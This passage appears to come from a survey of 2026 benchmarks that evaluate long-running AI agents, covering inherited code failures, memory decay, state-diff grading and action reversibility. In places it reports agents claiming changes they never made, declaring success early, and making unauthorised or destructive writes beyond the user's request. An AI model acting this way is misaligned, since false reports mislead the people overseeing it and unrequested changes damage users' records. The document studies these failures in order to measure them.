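*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* adds that control run. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, consists of 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects, each with three successive maintenance tasks. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own. The instruction, model, limits and hidden tests are the same both times. This resembles paired runs from a shared snapshot, except that the two starting points differ by one or two whole tasks rather than a single decision.

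The researchers first replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that the code passed all the accumulated tests, except a few that later changes had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's changes caused the failure.

Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier work (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both versions start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

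If success also requires all earlier tests to pass, the success rate is 33.6% when the agent builds on the developers' history and 19.6% when it builds on its own. Part of this 14.0-point drop follows from the definition of success, because an agent that inherits a failing test and does the new task perfectly still fails if it leaves the old fault alone.

To find the source of the loss, the researchers split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed all the earlier tests:

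| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, developers' history | All tests pass, agent's history | Change in success on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Two-thirds of the later tasks started from code that already failed earlier tests, and these cases account for about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss. Where the starting code passed, the disadvantage disappeared. After removing tasks that were already solved or that the researchers could not check, 619 pairs remained, and on these agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own history (interval −0.5 to +6.1).

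A case from the project python_unidiff shows how an agent's mistake on one task can make it fail the next. The developers converted a string into a file-like object before parsing it. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, split the string into lines instead, which dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent read its own code, copied the faulty approach into a second function and failed again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

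Some "inherited failures" look less like bugs. In 28% of all such failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the earlier task, so a feature was missing. In another 26%, the tests required names or function signatures that the agent's code didn't have, possibly only because the agent chose different ones. But the effect doesn't depend on these cases, because agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

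The finding about working code needs more caution because those 647 pairs come from episodes where the agent had already succeeded, which are probably the easier ones. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee a sound change. In the parse_crontab project, the agent had to make a program work under Python 3. The developers defined the old names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the current task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for two tasks. On the third, 8 of 10 tests failed because later code relied on the definitions the agent had never written. This is technical debt, and a test suite could not have detected it in advance. Still, among the 619 pairs, agents succeeded only when they started from their own history somewhat more often (53 times) than only when they started from the developers' history (36 times).

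### Untidy code or unrepaired failures?

SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al.) shows agents' code getting steadily worse, whereas SWE-Maintain finds that agents' code does no measurable harm as long as it works. These results are compatible because SlopCodeBench measures what the code looks like, while SWE-Maintain measures how it affects the next task.

Orlanski and colleagues' data suggest that erosion in a program's structure is only loosely connected to later results. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and on these figures the programs' growing size explains the increase better than their tangled structure does.

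In SWE-Maintain, untidy code has very little chance to accumulate because an agent inherits at most two of its own changes. The median developer patch altered 17 lines, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, so people had still written most of the inherited code, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent wrote every line. SWE-Maintain also found almost no difference in effort, with about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on tasks that agents solved from both histories, but two small changes are a weak test of a problem that is expected to build up over time.

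A better test is to clean up the code and see whether later work improves. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) did this in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. After each change, the harness gave the agent a list of functions that were too complex and lines that the agent's own tests had missed. A control group got the same instructions without the measurements. The feedback removed nearly all the erosion, which fell from 0.696 to about 0.01 for GPT-6 Luna. But the final programs' pass rate on hidden tests barely changed. The average change across four models was −1.7 points (interval −3.6 to +0.1).

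If tangled code caused many of the later failures, removing the tangles should have prevented some of them. But the agents may have moved complexity around more than they removed it. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. They also suspect that the programs are too small for good structure to pay off, and they note that agents already pass nearly all the individual tests, which leaves little to gain. (Strict success can still be rare in that situation, since a single failed test is enough to prevent it.)

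*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests newer models on longer sequences, using 280 chains of 20 coding requests drawn from the histories of 140 projects. On average, ten models completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of whole chains. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a model with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time.

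The researchers ran the same later request on human code, on agent code that had passed its tests, and on agent code with an unnoticed mistake. Working agent code was nearly as good a starting point as human code, with success rates within 4 points for every model. Requests failed about twice as often on code with a mistake. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request had failed, and on 61.1% when three or more had. This gap is exaggerated because harder chains of requests accumulate more failures, but the same requests also failed 9 to 19 points more often on broken code than on human code.

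The evidence so far suggests that unrepaired failures are the main problem, at least over 20 requests. Untidy code may still do some harm. Claude Fable 5 completed 95.1% of requests on human code and 92.8% on its own working code. If that small gap is real and each request is independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row drops from 37% to 22%. A benchmark with three tasks per episode could easily miss an effect of this size. None of these experiments measure how much harder agent-written code is for people to read.

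Evaluators therefore can't use erosion scores in place of later results. The tests of earlier steps are a much better warning sign, and they are easy to rerun.

### Stopping at the first failure

If unrepaired failures matter most, it also matters whether a benchmark lets agents continue after one. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ends the run at the first failed round and scores all remaining rounds zero. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in all, and both the code and the conversation carry over from round to round. Later rounds can overturn earlier requirements, for example by replacing one checksum method with another. After each round, the harness tests every requirement still in force, and the round fails if any test fails.

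EvoCode-Bench stops a run at the first failure because an agent's later results are hard to interpret once its code is broken. Stopping gives every run a clear point of first failure. An agent therefore always begins a round with code that has passed all its tests so far, and SWE-Maintain found no disadvantage in that situation. As a result, EvoCode-Bench cannot measure how much an unrepaired failure harms later work.

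Shen and colleagues report two scores. The persistent score counts a round if any of four attempts reaches it and passes. For the single-round score, the harness first applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, and the agent gets one attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest persistent score, 54.0%, and scored 76.7% on single rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score, 78.9%, but its persistent score of 44.0% ranked third. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two scores to the state of the code that agents had accumulated.

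The stopping rule could produce a gap like this by itself. Imagine an agent that passes 75% of rounds no matter what code it starts from. On a nine-round task, a single run that stops at the first failure earns on average

(0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁹) / 9 ≈ 31%

of the credit. With four independent attempts and credit for the best, the figure is about 65%. Real attempts tend to fail on the same hard rounds, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between. Claude Opus 4.7's 54.0% fits comfortably in that range, without any harm from inherited code.

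Another result from Shen and colleagues has a similar problem. They report that 57.0% of 21,234 failed rounds were solvable from a reference state, and they treat this as a controlled comparison. But the experiment logged only 3,657 executions, and the stopping rule allows at most one real failure in each, so more than four-fifths of the "failed" rounds must be ones the agent never attempted. The 57.0% figure mostly reflects how often agents solve ordinary rounds when they start from good code.

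Stopping at the first failure also leaves most of a long test unused. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has sequences of 100 change requests for a web server, with five changes in each request. Without test feedback, the best combination of model and harness passed 6.2 turns on average before its first failure, so almost all of the requests went unused. An agent with a constant 86% chance of passing each turn would get the same result, so one can't tell from the average whether the work was getting harder.

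Cuadron and Gupta let the run continue after a failure and grade every step. This takes more computing time than stopping at the first failure, but it records the later steps, and an evaluator can still calculate a first-failure score from the complete run.

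## Agents whose memory and surroundings change between sessions

A mistake in code affects later tasks through the files, but mistakes can also carry over through the agent's memory, even if the evaluator restores every file. When a session (one conversation or stretch of work) ends, the harness controls what the model will read in the next one. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same throughout. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in such agents by the memories, skills and other knowledge that the harness keeps and the agent reuses in later tasks.

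### How a fixed model changes

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe the process with one rule:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ)

Here Mₜ is the memory before session t, Hₜ is that session's conversation, and U is the procedure that writes the new memory. The settings θ include the model that writes the memory, its instructions and any length limit. If U rewrites the memory each time, a detail it drops in one session is missing from every later session.

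Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of decline, which they call aging. Compression loses details because the agent has to choose what to keep before it sees later questions. Interference occurs when the right fact is still stored but a search returns a similar entry, such as a neighbour's membership number instead of the user's. Revision errors occur when a fact changes but the agent still uses the old version. Maintenance errors follow an operator's intervention, such as replacing the model that writes the agent's notes.

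Old records can also affect an agent's actions when nobody asks about them. Ding and colleagues give two examples: a stored preference that silently sets the options of a tool call, and a saved credential that still grants access after the user meant it to expire.

### One miswritten note

A case from Zhu and colleagues shows how a small error in an agent's memory can cause wrong answers many sessions later. The agent, running GPT-4o mini, keeps a notebook that it edits after every session. In session 4 of a simulated history, the user mentions being loyal to VelvetEssence, a cosmetics brand, but the agent records it as the user's preferred *store*. By session 12, the notebook also says that a neighbour likes MoonAura cosmetics. That is now the only note containing the word "cosmetics", so when the user asks which cosmetics brand they are fond of, the agent answers "MoonAura". It gives the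 same answer in sessions 16 and 20.

After session 24, a single update deletes 86 notes and leaves five. In sessions 25 and 30, the agent says it doesn't know the brand. Later it names a colleague's favourite brand, and from session 40 it names a college roommate's.

In this test, answering a question doesn't change the memory, so a wrong answer does no further harm. An agent in real use might order MoonAura products, and the harness would record the purchase. The next reorder, the monthly budget and a birthday wish list could then all draw on that purchase, and correcting the original note wouldn't fix any of them. Accurate notes don't guarantee good actions. Agents in YC-Bench broke rules written in their own scratchpads, and agents in SMB Bench wrote down what was wrong without acting on it.

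### What fifty sessions do to a memory

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, plants facts in simulated conversations with six kinds of assistant, including a lifestyle planner and a software-planning assistant. The main histories have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, while the longer ones have 200 sessions. The researchers can vary one source of difficulty at a time: the length of the history, the number of similar facts about other people, how often a fact changes, and how many facts an answer must combine.

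In the main experiments, the agent learns the basic facts in the first eight sessions. The researchers then ask the same questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, so a falling score on these facts can't be due to harder questions, a possible explanation for the decline in SlopCodeBench.

The table gives results for five of the ten memory systems, all using GPT-6 Luna. The third column covers only facts still in memory, and the last compares runs with and without a change of model at session 30.

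| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Accuracy lost on stored facts | Changed facts answered with another version | Extra facts lost after the model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | not applicable |
| Notebook edited by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary rewritten every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
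| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
| SimpleMem (extracts facts, plans its searches) | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |

Storing an agent's full history is not enough to ensure that it recalls basic facts accurately. With the raw history and a search tool, accuracy on these facts at session 50 was 58% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for the much stronger GPT-6 Luna. With the whole history in the model's input instead, they scored 8% and 94%, respectively. A stronger model can make better use of the text in its input, but it can't use a passage that the search never returns.

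No memory system is best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues stress, but SimpleMem comes close, and with Claude Haiku 5.5 the self-edited notebook lost at most 4% on any measure. A good pairing of model and memory system therefore avoids most of the decline over 50 sessions. Some of the worst figures arise because the harness cuts off the end of a summary that exceeds its word limit twice. In one history, a fact moved towards the end of a growing summary until the harness cut it.

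Agents have more trouble with facts they must work out from a series of changes. After a fact had gone through 30 versions, GPT-6 Luna, with the full history in view, named the current version 83% of the time and the previous one 64% of the time. It counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time. A counter that the harness updates at each change would probably solve the counting problem, and Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such information in a structured form.

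Changing the model can improve or reduce how much an agent's memory retains. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept 21 percentage points more of its facts than in the control run. The reverse change lowered retention by 18 points. But the memory lost 64 points more when the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in the system that combines the latest session with a summary. Testing the new model with an empty memory would have given some warning, because Haiku 5.5 on its own had lost 88% of the facts by session 50 in the same system, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5.

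These losses are not forecasts for real assistants. To make the test hard enough within 50 sessions, the researchers gave each changing fact 24 versions, and facts such as a person's coworking space rarely change that often. However, direct questions are easier than real requests. Accuracy fell when the agent had to write an email to "my current nutritionist" and work out that it needed the nutritionist's name.

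### Which stage failed

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to store a fact, find it or use it. To separate these, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. P₁ is the accuracy of the agent as it normally runs. P₂ is its accuracy when a perfect search returns the relevant items from its own memory. P₃ is its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. Then

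retrieval error = P₂ − P₁
writing error = P₃ − P₂
use error = 1 − P₃

If the three accuracies are 60%, 75% and 98%, then 15 of the 40 percentage points lost come from retrieval, 23 from writing and 2 from use. A better search tool could therefore recover at most 15 points.

In one case, the researchers asked seven memory systems which bank the user's budgeting app worked with. Six gave the same wrong answer, a bank that somebody else's app worked with. A perfect search of the stored memories corrected three of the six. The other three needed the original conversation, because their memories no longer linked the right bank to the user's app.

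The method understates use errors because P₃ supplies clean evidence. For an agent using Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts, the use error at session 50 rose from 2% to 20% when the researchers mixed the same evidence into the text the agent had retrieved. The three errors are best used as a guide to which part to repair first.

### What an agent gains from experience

Memory is supposed to make an agent better over time. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure that benefit by running the same agent on the same problems in two ways. In one, the agent keeps its experience from earlier problems. In the other, it starts each problem afresh. The gain on problem t is

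gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

where r is the score. A problem that is hard for this agent is hard in both runs, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of difficulty. To compare different tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without)

An agent that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

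One of the six tasks has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering the layout helps. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong. Agents often kept incorrect early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

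Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history in the input achieved the highest normalized gain, 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that using the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support this for only some of those systems. With GPT-5.4, ACE gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost of using the full history, while Mem0 gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for the full history, at almost the same cost. The task sequences are also fairly short, with tens of problems each, which favours keeping the full history. A history covering months of work would eventually exceed the model's input limit.

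Gain is also a poor measure of how good an agent is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a normalized gain of 18.2%, yet its overall score was barely above that of GPT-5.4 starting fresh. In the database task, much of the measured gain arose because the agent without history often scored zero.

### Surroundings that change while the agent is idle

An agent's notes can become wrong between sessions, for example when a colleague moves a meeting. *ClawMark* (2026) tests for this with 100 office tasks, each lasting two to six simulated working days. Within a task, files, emails, calendar entries, a knowledge base and spreadsheets carry over from day to day, including any changes the agent made. The harness deletes the whole environment after each task.

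The harness changes the environment between days and reports only some of the changes in the morning message. In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for a warehouse fire. Overnight, the harness adds a sensor log and overwrites the table of rates, and the agent learns of neither change unless it looks.

In *ClawMark*, seven models each attempted the tasks once. Agents failed 56.5% of the checks for noticing silent changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20% of the tasks without any error, the most of any model. On the three-day tasks, six of the seven models scored lower on day 2, when the first outside changes arrive, than on day 1. *ClawMark* attributes this drop to the changes, but the work on day 2 may be harder, and the agent also inherits its mistakes from day 1. A control run without the overnight changes would help separate these causes.

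*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that consist mostly of waiting. The agents watch imitation websites and respond when something happens, for example by applying for a job when a suitable advert appears. Each task lasts up to ten minutes by default. Changes to a site persist during the task, and the harness resets the databases afterwards. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happens, which catches agents that report success before time runs out.

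Maldaner and colleagues tested three models on tasks that required waiting for a condition to hold on a page. Each model was tested with two ways of waiting. It could sleep for a chosen time and check again, or use a tool that monitored the page and woke it when the condition seemed to hold. Success rates ranged from 46% to 75%. When the tasks were extended to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69% with the monitoring tool at a median cost of $0.48, and 56% with sleep at a median cost of $4.65. Most failures with sleep happened because the agent gave up too early. Among successful runs, sleep had the faster median reaction time, 39 seconds against 55, so comparing reaction times alone would have favoured sleep despite its lower success rate and higher cost.

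*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the wait to weeks. It replays real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards, after the models' known training cutoffs. Its eight tasks include warning of sudden price moves on a prediction market and keeping a fund's records up to date. The agent's forecasts, records and recent context carry over each time it wakes, but the harness drops the oldest context beyond 60,000 tokens. Each run of a task starts from the same date.

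How the agent woke up strongly affected its performance. GPT-5.6 Luna recorded 10% of company filings correctly and on time when it chose its own sleep times, 61% when a schedule woke it, and 76% when it wrote a program to watch for them. But on the forecasting task, agents did worse with scheduled waking than when they chose their own sleep times, because the schedule led them to revise their forecasts too often and become overconfident.

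Agents tended to keep to their early choices. In the task of predicting popular Reddit posts, one agent that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs of the same model that checked every six hours scored 38. Another agent, which had to deliver a daily digest, worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks and tried to hand in the missing digests on the last day. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or waking method. Jin and colleagues treat part of this variation as a real weakness of long-lived agents, since one bad habit can affect a whole month.

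### Recorded events do not react

Replay gives every agent the same news at the same moment, which restores some of the comparability that resets provide. But the recorded events stay the same whatever the agent does. The environment state in such a test has two parts: the recorded part xₜ, such as prices and posts, and the part yₜ that the agent can change, such as its own forecasts. The second part follows

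yₜ₊₁ = G(yₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the agent's action, but the recording fixes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on before the run begins.

A replay does not change in response to the agent's actions. This hardly matters for a private alert about a price move, because one alert would probably not have moved the market. It matters more when the agent recommends Reddit posts. A real recommendation could bring readers and comments, and so help make the post popular, but in the replay the post gets exactly the comments it got in April 2026. Similarly, if an agent bought heavily in a replayed market, its purchases would not raise the price.

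Scripted events don't change in response to what an agent does. If an agent in *ClawMark* sends a client the wrong figure on Monday, Tuesday's emails are still the ones the task's author prepared. These tests can measure whether an agent notices a change and responds in time, but not how its actions affect what other people do next. Simulated customers, such as those in MerchantBench, do react, but only according to a designer's rules.

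## Finding damage by comparing the state before and after

An evaluator has to find out what the agent changed in its surroundings, whether they react to it or follow a script. The agent's own account can be wrong. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room but leaves the booking unchanged. Sometimes the tool is at fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found an operation in MedAgentBench, a test with medical records, that reports success to the agent without changing any record. The grader scores the message, so it doesn't detect that the records are unchanged.

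Checking that the agent reached the goal is better, but it misses everything else the agent did. In a task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint. The company's system also holds an internal ticket about the same problem. Four of eleven models sent the reply and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket. A grader that checks only for the reply gives these runs full marks.

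### Listing every change

A state diff is a list of everything added, changed or deleted between two recorded states. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use one to grade 224 office tasks. The agent works on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and each copy keeps its data in database tables. The harness saves the tables before the agent starts and again after it stops. It then matches records by their primary key, the identifier that is unique to each record:

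- inserted: the key exists only in the second copy
- deleted: the key exists only in the first copy
- updated: the key exists in both, but the contents differ

The harness ignores fields the task's designer marked as harmless, such as the time of the last update, and compares the remaining changes with a list of assertions. Each assertion specifies a kind of change, a table, conditions on the record's fields and the number of records that should match.

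Agent-Diff then applies a closed-world rule: any change that no assertion explains fails the task. The score for one task is

score = clean × (assertions satisfied / all assertions)

where clean is 1 if the agent made no unexplained change and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has to refund order 1042, which cost $40. It issues the refund but also deletes another customer's address.

| Record | Before | After | Result |
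|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042, status | paid | refunded | updated, as expected |
| Order 1042, last update | 09:00 | 10:15 | ignored |
| Refund 77 | none | $40 for order 1042 | inserted, as expected |
| Address 310 | 12 Mill Road | none | deleted, unexplained |

The task has two assertions, one for the order's new status and one for a single $40 refund. Both hold, but the agent also deleted an address, which neither assertion covers, so it scores 0. A grader that looked up only order 1042 and its refund would have given full marks. The grader must also check the number of records, because an agent that issued the refund twice would pass a check that only looked for a $40 refund.

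An evaluator can get the same protection by comparing the whole final database with one correct version. τ-bench does this, although Pysklo and colleagues describe τ-bench as checking only the target records.

Comparing states works only if the grader reads the right state. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose reward function resets the database, runs the reference solution and leaves the result in place. A separate harness that graded the run afterwards therefore read the database left by the reference solution instead of the agent's. An agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check. Running a do-nothing agent before the real ones is an easy way to find this kind of fault.

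### Which changes to allow

Under the closed-world rule, a designer has to foresee every harmless change, or careful agents will fail. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) also uses the opposite approach, a list of forbidden effects called "minefields", and an agent that causes any of them fails the task. Such a list is easier to write, but it misses any damage the designer didn't think of. The closed-world rule is therefore the better default for finding unexpected damage, even though someone has to review its false alarms.

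When state persists between tasks, the evaluator should compare each task's final state with the state at the start of that task. Otherwise, an address the agent deleted on Monday would count against it every day that week. But if the agent notices the missing address on Thursday and restores it, a strict rule would count the restored record as an unexplained insertion and fail Thursday's task. The designer therefore needs an exception for changes that repair earlier damage.

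The second complication is that the agent may not be the only one changing the state. In Agent-Diff, only the agent acts, so it caused every difference. In ClawMark, the harness alters files and records overnight, so a simple comparison would mix those changes with the agent's. A log that records who made each write would separate them.

### Unauthorised changes in successful runs

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces SABench, which scores reaching the goal separately from staying within the user's authorisation. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each one specifies a set A of permitted writes, meaning operations that change the state. The grader takes the log of the agent's successful writes, W, and replays it on the starting state to check the goal. It then looks for collateral damage:

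collateral damage = writes in W that are not in A

Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that reached the goal.

The second figure overstates how often an agent does the requested job and also makes an unauthorised change. In 45 tasks the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent should ask before it changes anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so SABench counts every run on them as having reached the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 "successful" runs with collateral damage. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%, 95% interval 2.2 to 6.4) included an unauthorised write.

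Collateral damage was much more common when the agent failed. The published counts imply that 85 of the 239 failed runs on unambiguous tasks, or 36%, contained an unauthorised write. An evaluator who examined only successful runs would miss most of the damage on these tasks.

Models with similar success rates caused very different amounts of collateral damage. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but their rates of collateral damage were 7.5% and 23.9%. When the researchers told three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named, collateral damage fell by 52–71% on a harder subset of tasks, and goal completion fell by 13–17 percentage points. A test that scored only goal completion would have missed the reduction in damage.

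The results depend on which changes the designer counts as damage. SABench lets an agent mark an email as read when replying to it, but allows few other extra changes. If only writes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people judged 106 writes without seeing SABench's classifications. They reached a clear majority on 78, and their majority judgment matched SABench's on 72 of those. The other 28 had no clear majority, so a good share of cases are open to dispute.

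SABench also misses damage from duplicate writes, which Agent-Diff can detect. It treats the agent's writes as a set, in which identical items count once, so sending an authorised reply twice does not count as collateral damage.

### The same task twenty times

An agent that leaves the database in the right state once may not do so on the next attempt. ThinkingBox-Bench tests this with 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including a hotel-booking firm and a car insurer. A simulated customer supplies details when the agent asks for them. The grader then compares the final database with a single correct version, and the run fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. This design excludes tasks with several defensible outcomes.

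Microsoft first ran 12 models on every task 20 times, with a fresh copy of the records each time. The best of them, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of its runs. It passed at least once on 91.12% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 25.25% (128 tasks). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) added newer models. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of its runs, barely more than GPT-5.4, but it passed all 20 times on 47.53% of the tasks, which makes it much more reliable for repeated work.

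A run can fail without causing damage. Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures mainly to a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover, and about 10% to a change that left the records wrong. These shares can't be used as a rate of damage because each failure gets only one label, so a run with both an unrecovered error and a harmful write may be counted only in the first group.

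### Starting from untidy records

A diff can only reveal damage to things that exist at the start, such as somebody's address, so the starting state needs unrelated records, old mistakes and half-finished work. *ClawForge* generates starting states in which tasks, calendars, emails and files are partly complete, out of date or contradictory. Its benchmark has 362 tasks in 17 scenarios.

In one task, the agent resumes work on a product release in New York. The next step is already on the task board and the meeting is in the calendar. Only a handoff file and a summary email are missing, and the user asks the agent to leave the rest alone. An agent that creates all four items duplicates the first two and fails. The same actions would have been correct in an empty environment. Success on tasks of this type ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. *ClawForge* attributes the gap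 to whether the agent inspects what exists before it acts.

Another task requires the opposite judgement. The board contains an outdated follow-up task for a release in Seattle, and the agent must remove it and create the correct task and meeting. Agents often either removed the old task or created the new one, but not both. No model succeeded on more than about 17% of these tasks. Some of the failures may be due to the grader, which requires a removal and a new item and so might fail an agent that corrected the old task by editing it.

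The best of seven models, all dating from the first half of 2026 or earlier, passed 45.3% of tasks across all scenarios. SABench's results also suggest that the starting state affects how often agents cause collateral damage. Such damage occurred in 21–22% of runs where the target was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, and in 9–11% of other runs.

### What the final comparison misses

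Some harm leaves no difference between the copies of the state from before and after the agent's run. Suppose an agent deletes a shared file at 10:00 and restores it under the same identifier at 10:20. The diff is empty, though nobody could open the file for twenty minutes. A log of every write contains both operations.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, show that such a log can change a ranking. They replayed every logged call from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test that compares only the state after each of the user's turns, and failed any conversation in which the agent made an unrequested destructive call or wrongly repeated a write. On the 200 basic conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 71.5% to 69.0%, which reversed their order. These drops don't directly measure harm, because every conversation that lost its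 pass had ended in the correct recorded state, and some of the extra calls may only have saved the same text to a file again.

The diff is still necessary when there is a log of writes. If an agent runs a script that alters 300 records, its log may contain a single command, while the diff lists all 300 records.

Neither method reliably detects disclosure. An agent that opens a confidential salary file changes nothing, and SABench's log leaves out operations that only read data. If the agent then emails the figures to someone, the email appears in both the log and the diff because sending it is a write, but figures mentioned in the agent's final reply appear in neither. Only 30 of ThinkingBox-Bench's 507 tasks check the final reply, in some cases to see whether the agent revealed confidential information about a hotel. To find disclosures, an evaluator needs a log of reads and the full text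 of what the agent told people.

Effects in other systems are also easy to miss. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of the recorded state because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for judging whether the agent completed its task, but deleting a calendar entry by mistake may send a cancellation to forty guests, even if the entry is then restored. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes the request an agent sends, the change a service makes, and the effect on the business. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may charge the customer twice. Only the payment service's records show whether both requests in the agent's log took effect.

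Mistakes that do harm only later are the hardest to detect. The Berkeley test doesn't compare the agent's current working folder, so an agent can end a task in the wrong folder and still pass. The mistake does no harm until a later command deletes files there. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar case in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The grader accepted two final states as correct, but the same later call gave different results in each because the recorded state left out the random-number generator.

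Recording more of the state would solve both problems, but it wouldn't help with a mistake inside a change the agent was supposed to make. For the table with the missing filter in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a diff would list a new table and an assertion would account for it. A log would include the faulty write but wouldn't mark it as faulty. Once later reports turn out to be inflated, the log can help an evaluator trace them back to that write. To find the fault sooner, the evaluator has to check the table's contents or give the agent more tasks that use it.

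## Which actions can be undone, and whether agents repair their mistakes

The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can still repair it once someone finds it. An agent that renames the wrong file can change the name back, but an agent that emails a client list to a competitor can't retrieve the list by deleting its own copy of the message.

### Five classes of action

Three recent papers sort actions by how reversible they are, each for a different purpose. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) labels 536 real tools to determine when a harness should ask for permission. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks any tool call it cannot find a way to undo.

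| Class | Example | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | reading a file | idempotent | R0 | no label |
| Exactly reversible | renaming a private file | reversible | R1 | T1 |
| Reversible within a limit | a booking with free cancellation for 24 hours | no separate class | no separate class | T2 |
| Compensable at a cost | a booking with a cancellation fee | compensable | R2 | T3 |
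| Irreversible | deleting the only copy of a record | irreversible | R4 | T4, T5 |

Waghmare and Sufi also define a class, R3, for damage that only a human or an open-ended effort can repair. Kang and colleagues split irreversible actions into those that use something up (T4) and those that affect the outside world (T5).

The schemes classify some common actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, and Kang and colleagues do the same for outbound messages. An evaluator who reports "irreversible actions per run" therefore has to state which scheme the count uses.

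Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

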